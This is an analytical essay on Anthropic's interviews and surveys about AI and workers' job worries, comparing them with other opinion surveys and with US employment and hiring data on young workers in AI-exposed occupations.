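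Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what AI can do by using it. Workers with above-average fear were more likely than those with less fear to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and less likely to use it for writing (33.9% against 48.5%). Seeing AI do a central part of one's job may well be more worrying than having it polish a letter. However, these task figures are not adjusted for occupation, so they partly compare programmers with everyone else. The link with hours could also run the other way, if people who fear for their jobs practise more with AI to keep up.

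Hours of use don't measure speed, however, and a survey that asked about productivity found almost the opposite of Anthropic's pattern. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 US household heads, surveyed in December 2025, the same month as Anthropic's interviews. Respondents rated how far they agreed that they felt more productive at work since the introduction of AI, and said whether they worried about losing their job to it. The analysis covers those who worked and had some exposure to AI, and adjusts for income, location, industry, age, education and gender.

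Worry about job loss was most common among workers who were neutral about whether they had become more productive, at 21.2%. It was 6.4% among those who strongly disagreed that they had, and 6.1% among those who strongly agreed. This last group was small, at 6% of the people analyzed, or fewer than 80, but a gap of 15 points is still hard to explain by chance.

The low worry among those without gains is easy to reconcile with the U. They made up 47% of the people analyzed and had not handed any tasks to AI, probably because it didn't suit their jobs. Such people would rarely have a Claude account, and fewer still would spend 15 minutes talking to it. The artists in Anthropic's study, by contrast, had tried AI and were watching it take over their market.

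The two surveys' results differ at the other end of the scale. In Anthropic's interviews, worry rose as people went from no change in speed to much faster. In the Boston Fed survey, it fell as people went from neutral to strongly more productive. The difference in questions may explain some of this. A worker can finish tasks much faster without becoming more valuable to her employer, and the Boston Fed researchers think that those with the strongest gains felt secure because their employers benefited. Neutral workers were also the most likely to face new and unmanageable expectations (19%, against 9% of those with the strongest gains). The developer whose project managers assigned harder tickets after AI arrived would fit that description.

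This would also explain the link with hours of use. People who spend many hours with AI but gain little from it could be more worried than light users or those who have mastered it. The Decoder reports that in a separate Anthropic study of Americans, people who used AI daily at work worried less about job loss than those who didn't use it at all.

The U could also have come from what people chose to talk about in Anthropic's interviews. Someone who discussed recipes would have given Claude no evidence of speed or job threat. It's unclear from the main text whether Claude left such people out or scored them as 4, "no change". If it scored them as 4, they would have lowered the middle of the U only because they hadn't talked about work. People who tend to speak dramatically might also describe both their speed and their prospects that way.

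Anthropic has enough interviews to separate most of these explanations. It could redraw the chart for software engineers alone, leaving out anyone who said nothing about speed. If worry still rose with speedup, differences between occupations could not be the reason. It could also compare employees with founders and people with side projects. A founder who builds a website in five days has no employer who could cut her job, and the landscaper's music application doesn't affect his landscaping work. If shrinking task times cause the worry, it should rise steeply among employees whose own work has become faster, and hardly at all among the other two groups.

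## What other surveys found

Massenkoff and Huang wanted other surveys to check their findings by asking people directly about AI and work. Anthropic has published three such surveys since April 2026, one of Claude users and two of the American public. The polling company Gallup separately asked American workers about their own jobs, as did Hartley and colleagues.

### The monthly survey of Claude users

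Anthropic invites a new random group of users to its Economic Index Survey each month. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and respondents state their occupation, so Anthropic doesn't have to use Claude to infer it.

The first results, from June, cover about 9,700 people. Anthropic linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Inviting people at random avoids some of the self-selection in the December interviews, but people can still ignore the invitations, and the five-session minimum excludes light users. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Another 23% worked in management, and only 12% of respondents were women.

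Anthropic asked how likely respondents were to lose a job they wanted to keep, for any reason, within the next 12 months, and 10% answered "likely" or "very likely". When an open question asked what was driving their forecasts, 38% of this group pointed to AI. So about 3.8% of all respondents thought they would probably lose their job within a year and gave AI as a reason. This is close to Ninzaverse's estimate that 4% of senior respondents in the December interviews perceived a job threat, but the April measure had no fixed time limit and included people whose role was only shrinking.

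The 10% is slightly below the rate at which US workers actually lose their jobs in a year. But Anthropic's respondents tend to have stable office jobs, so 10% may still be more than they would expect in ordinary times.

Early-career respondents were again the most concerned about job loss, and they thought AI could do the largest share of their work. People with at least 15 years of experience put that share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year, and more often said that AI couldn't build trust or manage people. The April finding about career stage therefore holds when people are asked directly. Some of the difference in concern may have nothing to do with AI, since new employees tend to lose their jobs more often.

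Respondents were more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. If they were right, entry-level work would be collapsing, so it's hard to take their estimates as literal forecasts.

Anthropic also asked respondents what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, with five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% chose 30% to 60% of tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and 4% chose the band above that. These add up to 51%, but the headline overstates the result because the lowest of the three bands starts at 30%. The share who would say "half or more" could be anywhere from 18% to 51%.

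Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do more of their tasks in 12 months than it already could, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them by then. Software engineers and construction managers expected about the same increase, although they differed on how much AI could already do.

### Delegating more, using AI more and working faster

One June result seems to contradict the April study. Anthropic asked respondents how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. People with a higher share of automated sessions (those handed over to Claude) were more likely to expect a positive effect on all six. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job, and it hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people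 had used Claude.

The Decoder calls these people "the heaviest Claude users", but Anthropic did not measure how much they used Claude. Someone who had only six sessions but handed over the whole task each time would have an automated share of 100%, while a novelist who spent all day discussing her plot with Claude would have a very low one.

The automated share doesn't measure speed either. In April, Anthropic found that people who described larger speedups perceived more threat to their jobs. Someone can save five minutes by delegating a small task, or halve the time a report takes by working through it with Claude. But people who delegate a lot probably also save a lot of time, so the different measures may not fully explain why people with larger speedups were nervous and people who delegated more were optimistic.

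The way Anthropic counted the answers could explain more of it. Its June analysis compared the shares of people who expected a *positive* effect, which groups those who expected no effect with those who expected harm. Suppose 25% of light delegators expected AI to improve their job security, 60% expected no change and 15% expected harm, while the figures for heavy delegators were 40%, 30% and 30%. Heavy delegators would look more optimistic in the June analysis, although twice the share of them expected harm. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the negative answers too.

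People can also be optimistic about pay while being nervous about their job. A programmer might expect higher pay for those who keep their jobs, but not be sure of keeping his own.

The link with delegation may be stronger than it looks, because 20 sessions give only a rough picture of how someone uses Claude. A person who delegates half of their sessions could easily appear in the data as delegating 40% or 60%, and such errors usually weaken a correlation. But Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could lead people both to delegate more and to expect good things from it.

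### Why 64% of Americans worried, but only a fifth of Claude users

In the first Anthropic Public Record survey, which Anthropic (2026) published on 12 June, 64% of Americans were worried that AI would cause job losses. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The results are weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race, and the national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

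YouGov asked people which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally, and how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose "somewhat worried" or higher, which covers every answer but the lowest. Job loss came first, followed by cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

The poll's 64% is 44 percentage points higher than the one fifth of interview respondents who voiced concern about displacement. Timing can't explain the gap, because the last week of the poll overlapped with the December interviews. Both figures include worry about other people's jobs. The main differences are who answered and how they were asked.

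In the poll, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job loss. If Claude users would have answered the same list similarly, polling the public instead of users accounts for roughly 10 points of the 44-point gap, and the format accounts for the other 34.

This estimate could be far off, since Claude users differ from daily users at work and most of the interview respondents lived outside the US. Location probably matters less, because concern about jobs and the economy was only about 2 points higher among North American respondents than among all respondents. The difference in population would explain more than half of the gap only if fewer than 42% of Claude users said they were worried when shown the list. That is possible, but it would be much lower than the share among daily users at work.

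A list reminds people of worries they wouldn't have brought up. Interview respondents voiced 2.3 concerns on average. In the poll, at least a quarter of Americans worried about each of the 20 harms. Together with the figures for the top three, this means that the average American worried about at least six of them:

0.64 + 0.56 + 0.52 + (17 × 0.25) = 5.97

People expressed at least 2.6 times as many concerns when given the list as in the interviews, and worry about job loss was 3.2 times as common (64% against 20%), so most of the increase isn't specific to jobs. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic sorted the interview answers into 13 main categories, and a longer list gives people more concerns to choose from.

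Counting even mild unease as worry also raised the figure. Anthropic let people choose only three hopes from a list of 17, and it warned readers not to compare the percentages for hopes with those for fears. With the same limit on fears, far fewer than 64% might have picked job loss.

### Daily users worried less about jobs in general

Among people who didn't use AI, 70% worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it daily at work. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may give people useful skills or show them its limits.

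The gap was just as large for cognitive dependency, which worried 46% of people who used AI daily at work and 62% of those who never used it there. Americans who used AI every day for both work and private life were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. This suggests that much of the difference comes from a general attitude to AI. People who like AI probably use it more and see less danger in it, and people who fear it may avoid it. Non-users also include retired people, who can worry about job loss even though they no longer work.

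Answers in these surveys also depended on whose job people had in mind. When pollsters asked workers about their own jobs, AI users were more worried than other workers.

Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees from 4 to 19 February 2026. Gallup asked them how likely it was that their current job would be eliminated within five years because of "new technology, automation, robots or AI" (as quoted in Fortune, 2026). Eighteen percent said "very" or "somewhat" likely, up from 15% in 2025. These figures would also include workers worried about technology other than AI like Claude, such as warehouse sorting machines.

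In organizations that had adopted AI, 23% of employees thought their job was likely to be eliminated. These organizations employed 41% of the people surveyed, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 14% or 15%.

Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* compares four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. Usually, 3% to 4% of workers said their job was "very likely" to be eliminated. In most waves, the rate among people who used AI daily or several times a week was more than double that among less frequent users.

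Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in the US in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked for the percentage chance that respondents would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". The average answer was 20% among all workers, 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Before March 2026 they asked this only of people who used AI at work, so the average for all workers comes from the March 2026 wave alone.

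That 20% is the average risk workers estimated, not the share who expected to lose their jobs, so it measures something different from the one fifth of Claude users who mentioned displacement. A minority with very high estimates pulls up the average. Hartley and colleagues show that 53% of non-users and 40% of AI users put the risk below 5%, and only about one AI user in ten put it above 50%.

| Survey | Question | Result |
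|---|---|---|
| December 2025 interviews | Fears about AI in general, with no list | About 20% mentioned displacement, including other people's |
| Public Record, November and December 2025 | Worry about job loss, from a list of 20 harms | 64% at least "somewhat worried" |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Own job eliminated by technology within five years | 18% "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| Hartley and colleagues, March 2026 | Probability of losing own job to generative AI within two years | 20% on average |
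| Economic Index Survey, spring 2026 | Losing own job for any reason within 12 months | 10% "likely" or "very likely" |

Opinion changed too little over these months to explain such different results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so there may have been no change.

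A programmer could well fear for her own job and still expect AI to do more good than harm, while a retired non-user might fear for his grandchildren's jobs. This would reconcile the Public Record with the surveys of workers. It also fits Anthropic's March report, in which general worry about displacement was evenly spread.

Users probably worry more partly because of their occupations, since people in exposed jobs have more use for AI. How employers treat their workers also seems to matter. Makridis found that the link between frequent AI use and fear of displacement was 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who felt most respected at work than among those who felt less respected. The link was 11.1 points smaller among workers who felt that their organization cared about their wellbeing. Both results held when Gallup followed the same workers over time. Freelancers have no employer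 to reassure them, and they were probably overrepresented in the December interviews.

### The public and Anthropic's own staff

Expectations about AI itself could also explain why some people worry more than others about jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 16 October, compared the views of US adults with those of Anthropic's employees.

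The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online from 11 to 23 August 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. Half were asked about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees from 9 to 12 August, all about 2030. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers, so the results describe people who were willing to guess.

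Employed US adults and Anthropic's staff largely agreed on what AI could do at the time but disagreed widely on what it would be able to do later. On average, the US workers thought AI would be able to cover 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of the US workers.

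Claude users seem to be closer to the staff than the public is. In the June survey, they thought AI could already do an average of 29% of their work, counting each of the top three bands at its midpoint and even if everyone else had answered zero. So Claude users in spring 2026 apparently thought AI could already do about as much of their work as US workers expected by 2030. One question was about tasks and the other about hours, but the gap between the two groups is a good reason not to treat Claude users' expectations as those of workers in general.

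Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The relationship was very similar among US workers and Anthropic staff. Most of the staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less, according to Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026). The rate at the time was 4.2%. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how that would affect jobs.

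This supports the idea behind the April study, that people judge the threat to jobs partly by how much of their own work AI can do. But someone who is impressed by AI in general may give high answers to both questions. The April comparison avoids this problem because Anthropic took its exposure scores from usage logs rather than respondents' opinions. Expecting high unemployment is also different from expecting to lose one's own job.

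### Which April findings other surveys repeated

The main April finding, that people in more exposed occupations worry more about their own jobs, has the best independent support. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations put their risk of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. Makridis also reports more fear in exposed occupations, and the gap began to widen in early 2026. Both used Eloundou's ratings of what a language model could do, so the pattern doesn't depend on Claude's usage logs or on Claude's reading of interviews.

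Hartley and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 21% against 16%, which is a ratio of about 1.3 rather than three. They compared workers above and below the median, while Anthropic compared the top and bottom quarters, which would make its difference larger. Average probabilities also vary less than the share of people with a strong fear. But people in exposed occupations may have been more likely to bring up their jobs in Anthropic's interviews, and a direct question removes that source of error. The April survey is therefore better evidence that people in exposed occupations worry more about losing their jobs than it is of how much more they worry.

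In June, Anthropic reported that people in occupations with higher observed exposure thought AI could do more of their work. It didn't report in the main text whether these people were also more likely to expect to lose their jobs. Anthropic already has the data to check this, and doing so would be the closest retest of the April result.

The June survey found the same career-stage pattern, but only among Claude users. It did not find the regional pattern reported in March. In the interviews, concern about jobs and the economy was more common in North America and Western Europe than in most poorer regions. In the June survey, respondents in lower-income countries were more concerned about job loss, both for themselves and for others. The June question covered job loss for any reason, and work may be less secure in those countries regardless of AI. People there may also have had these worries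 in December without mentioning them.

The interviews also ranked new abilities (scope) 8 points above speed, but the order reversed when Anthropic asked about productivity directly, with 86% of respondents reporting gains in speed and 82% in scope. Most people evidently experience both, and which one they mention first is weak evidence of which matters more.

Gallup's results partly support Anthropic's April finding that workers in the best-paid occupations had large productivity gains. Among US employees who used AI, 21% of leaders said it had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees without a leadership role. Kemp also reports strong gains among healthcare, technical and professional workers. According to a footnote in the April report, managers remained level with computing workers at the top even after Anthropic removed people running one-person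 businesses, so founders alone don't explain the managers' high scores.

The large gains among low-paid workers are more doubtful. Gallup found that service and office support workers were more likely than others to say that AI had little effect on their productivity or reduced it. Gallup asked about people's jobs, so a landscaper's music application wouldn't have counted.

Nobody has replicated the U-shaped link between speedup and perceived job threat using the same measures. The Boston Fed survey came closest and found little worry among workers with the strongest productivity gains. Sacher and colleagues could test part of the link because they asked people how much time AI saved them and what they expected to happen to unemployment. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26% said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, which gives a large group with big speedups to compare with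 the rest.

No survey has directly retested who benefits from the productivity gains, either. In the June survey, 57% of respondents felt AI had made their skills more valuable, but that figure doesn't measure how the gains were split between them and their employers or clients.

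## What employment figures show

AI could take work from programmers or customer service representatives in several ways, which would show up in different statistics. Layoffs would raise unemployment, but if employers stopped replacing people who left, hiring would fall and the occupation would shrink without anyone losing a job. Through mid-2026, researchers found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no general loss of jobs in the US economy. They found that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but they disagree about how much of this AI caused.

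These figures are all American, while at least seven in ten of the people Anthropic interviewed lived elsewhere.

### Unemployment

In their March 2026 paper for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory looked first at unemployment because unemployed people want a job and don't have one, whereas fewer vacancies in one occupation need not hurt anyone if a related occupation has more. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployed respondents report their last job, so the researchers could give them an exposure score too.

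They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% whose occupations score zero, and checked whether the gap changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 3.5% in the exposed group and from 5% to 5.3% in the other, the estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points.

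The method removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, so it would also miss job losses from AI that were spread evenly over both. Another shock can also look like an effect of AI if it hits one group harder. The pandemic, for example, raised unemployment much more among the unexposed workers, who more often had to work in person.

Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen very slightly in the exposed group relative to the unexposed one, but Massenkoff and McCrory couldn't distinguish the change from zero. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues still didn't see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, a rate the Federal Reserve associates with full employment (Fortune, 2026).

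Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect an effect on unemployment of roughly 1 percentage point or more, so the result doesn't rule out smaller effects. They would easily have seen a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment would rise to 43% in the exposed group and from 4% to 13% nationally.

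Smaller losses could go unnoticed, because most people who lose a job find another. For example, if 5 out of every 100 exposed workers lost their jobs to AI over two years, about 0.2 of the 100 would lose their job each month. If each took five months to find new work, only about one would be out of work because of AI at any given time. That is at the limit of what the method can detect, and it would miss the losses if the search took three months.

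The share of December respondents who saw a threat to their jobs may also have been about five percentage points higher in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed quarter. Even if all of those additional fears came true within two years, this comparison would therefore barely change.

Some of the worry would never show up in unemployment figures. The visual-effects artist had lost small jobs to video generators, but anyone who does even an hour of paid work in the week covered by the employment survey counts as employed. An employee whose role has shrunk also counts as employed. Anthropic counted both experiences as perceived job threats.

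### Young people starting exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at hiring. The Current Population Survey follows the same people for several months, so they could count how many workers aged 22 to 25 had started a new job since the month before. The share starting a job each month stayed at about 2% in occupations with no exposure. From 2024, it fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed occupations.

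Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT, young people started exposed jobs at a rate 14% below that of 2022. The result was only just statistically significant. On the other hand, the average includes 2023, before the two groups clearly diverged, so it may understate the later fall. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. (The first version of the chart had the labels of the two groups reversed, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March, according to TechInformed.)

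Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat, but a graduate who never gets a first programming job has no last job to report, so she isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. She might also go back to university or take a job in a shop. Massenkoff and McCrory mention these possibilities, and also that young people may have stayed in the jobs they had. They add that surveys may measure job changes badly.

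Payroll records are more precise. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles pay for over 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published their findings in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

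They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with that in less exposed ones, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89:

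shortfall = 1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young people make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change for them hardly affects the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether young people were losing jobs exposed to AI or not getting them in the first place. Young workers had become less likely to quit or lose their jobs since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The difference in employment between these occupations therefore came from slower hiring of young people in the exposed ones.

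A general slump in hiring could produce part of this pattern without AI. Workers drop out of the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks unless employers keep hiring. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring slump would shrink this age group more there than in other jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, so this can't be the whole explanation.

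Their most specific evidence for AI's role comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates automated use, where people hand tasks to Claude, from augmentative use. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automated use, while augmentative use had no clear link to their employment. For workers aged 41 and over, more augmentative use went with slightly higher employment growth.

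Because observed exposure gives more weight to automated use, the occupations where respondents worried more are broadly the kind in which young people's employment has fallen, including software development and customer service. But most people in these occupations are over 25, and their employment has not fallen in the payroll data.

### Education, interest rates and the pandemic

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline. The link between the decline and AI exposure held when they left out computing occupations or technology firms, and when they adjusted for remote work. It became much weaker when they adjusted for education.

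Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points, which was only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

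Neither estimate is clearly better. If employers have become warier of young graduates because the pandemic disrupted their education, the smaller estimate is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues were trying to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

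Employment figures can't easily separate the effect of AI from trouble among graduates, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. But among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

Another complication is that part of the decline came before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in exposed jobs held up unusually well early in the pandemic, rising 13 points relative to unexposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic gain, and that had happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If employers had just been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

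Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that generative AI may not be the root cause of the deterioration. They first posted the paper in January 2026 and revised it in October. They used monthly claims for unemployment benefits from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups in each state. The risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterward.

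The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues ignored interest rates, exposed occupations seemed to have done much worse since ChatGPT's release. That extra effect almost disappeared when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. Researchers could easily attribute the effect of higher rates to AI if they only compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

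This fits Massenkoff and McCrory's finding on unemployment, but it fits the payroll study less well. Benefit claims cover people who have lost a job, and the payroll study found that the problem was in hiring, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, in some cases a year before.

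But their LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI began to affect hiring later, as it became more capable. The shortfall in the payroll data grew from July 2025 to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. The check is imperfect because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

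Frank and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates who had taken courses more exposed to AI got their first job sooner, and earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. This fits poorly with the view that AI has devalued what graduates learn, but the result covers only graduates who found a job within three years, so it leaves out those who had the most trouble.

Both groups may be largely right. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have started the decline, with AI prolonging it from about 2024. An AI tool's release date can't settle how much AI contributed, since employers may also base hiring on what they expect AI to do. But it's uncertain whether those expectations affect hiring. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities thought more white-collar work could be automated, but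 didn't change their hiring plans.

The 19% shortfall also may not hold for all young Americans. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell only 2.2 points behind, a gap that could have been due to chance. The gaps in the two sources were similar in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) and differed most in education, health and public administration.

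Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey. The ADP sample also consists mostly of larger firms. If young people are joining small startups instead, their jobs would be missing from it.

### The missing white-collar jobs

According to a broader estimate from November 2026, the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report this shortfall from a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers train and change jobs, backed by about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*.

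The 1.5 million figure is an estimated shortfall in jobs, not a count of people who lost them. About 700,000 of it is the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, a period in which the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had held. This second part assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at the same rate without AI, which it might not have.

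The researchers believe the fall of 700,000 reflects workers "not being hired in the first place" rather than layoffs, which agrees with the payroll study. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but virtually unchanged in the broader economy.

The study's subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute gives it, says that AI is "narrowing the first rung of office careers". But the study also lists higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes of the missing jobs. Heavy pandemic hiring matters particularly for the 700,000 figure, because it means a count starting in April 2023 may begin from an unusually high level.

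The entry-level postings are better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than the total, since industries that use AI a lot are compared with the whole economy. But the 3% to 8% drop in the entry-level share is modest, and industries that adopt AI quickly may also be the ones that overhired.

White-collar employment fell by about 2% from April 2023, while employment in the most exposed occupations in the ADP sample grew by 4% from November 2022. The two figures cover different jobs and periods, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that stayed in business and kept using ADP throughout. Such firms tend to grow faster than average, so a small national decline could easily fail to show up in their sample.

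### Junior hiring at Anthropic

National statistics rarely show why an employer didn't hire someone, but Anthropic can ask its own managers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff records, hiring decisions and use of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory were among the coauthors.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures showing that the share of juniors among new technical employees had dropped from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Job postings for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, the month of the interviews with Claude users.

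Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than before, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff grew from 100 to 300, for example, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 (21%) to 42 (14%). The falling share shows that Anthropic's growth created few openings for juniors, but it doesn't show that the company dismissed any.

In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar explanation in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

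This is more direct evidence about motives than the payroll data, but it comes from one very unusual company. By August, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Wilmers and colleagues think the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. But it could also be a poor guide, because a famous, fast-growing AI company can attract experienced engineers whom most employers couldn't get, and might prefer them even without AI.

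Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing in the Guardian, shortly before the company was expected to list its shares. The managers' explanation needs outside confirmation, but the fall in the junior share is a simple count, and misstating it before a listing would be risky.

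### Did worry come before the figures or after them?

Observed exposure is the basis of what Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) calls an early-warning system, but workers' worry might be an even earlier sign of job losses. An accountant notices at once when AI speeds up her tasks, but her employer might not employ fewer accountants until one retires, and employment figures would change only after that.

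The weak job market could also have caused some of the worry. By December 2025, young people had been struggling to get jobs exposed to AI for at least a year, and the first version of the payroll study had been out for four months. A junior programmer whose friends couldn't find work had good reason to feel insecure, whether AI or interest rates were to blame. Fewer young people were leaving their jobs, but losing one is worse when few employers are hiring. This insecurity could help explain why early-career respondents perceived a threat to their jobs about twice as often as senior ones.

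The worry could also be mistaken. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Jobs exposed to AI could also keep growing if, for example, cheaper accounting leads clients to ask for more of it. Workers might also be right that their occupation is in trouble but wrong to blame AI. If the cause is high interest rates, lower rates would bring the jobs back.

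Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by tracking worry and hiring in each occupation over several years. If worry gives an early warning, hiring in the occupations whose workers were most worried in December 2025 should later be weaker than its earlier trend would predict. If worry follows the figures, hiring should fall first, and worry should rise some months later and ease once hiring recovers. If the worry is mistaken, hiring in the occupations with the most worried workers should be no weaker than in the others.

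The comparison should be between occupations with similar exposure, because exposure alone predicts weaker hiring of young people. Suppose two occupations both have 50% exposure, and hiring was falling by 5% a year in each before the interviews. In the first, 12% of respondents felt threatened, and in the second, 4% did. If hiring then falls by 25% in the first and 10% in the second, the workers probably knew something that wasn't in the usage logs. One pair could differ by chance, so the pattern would have to hold across many occupations.

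Such a test also needs a deadline. Without one, people could excuse any failed prediction by saying it hasn't come true yet. The measure of perceived job threat covered only the present and the near future, so a deadline of two or three years would be generous. The payroll figures through June 2026 cover only the first six months of that period, and the decline they show began well before the interviews.

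Anthropic could get an answer sooner by contacting the December respondents again and asking who still has the same job. It could compare those who had described a threat with others in the same occupation who hadn't. Much of the data on whole occupations already exists. Anthropic's monthly survey covers job prospects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly employment figures by occupation.

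## How the press and commentators read the survey

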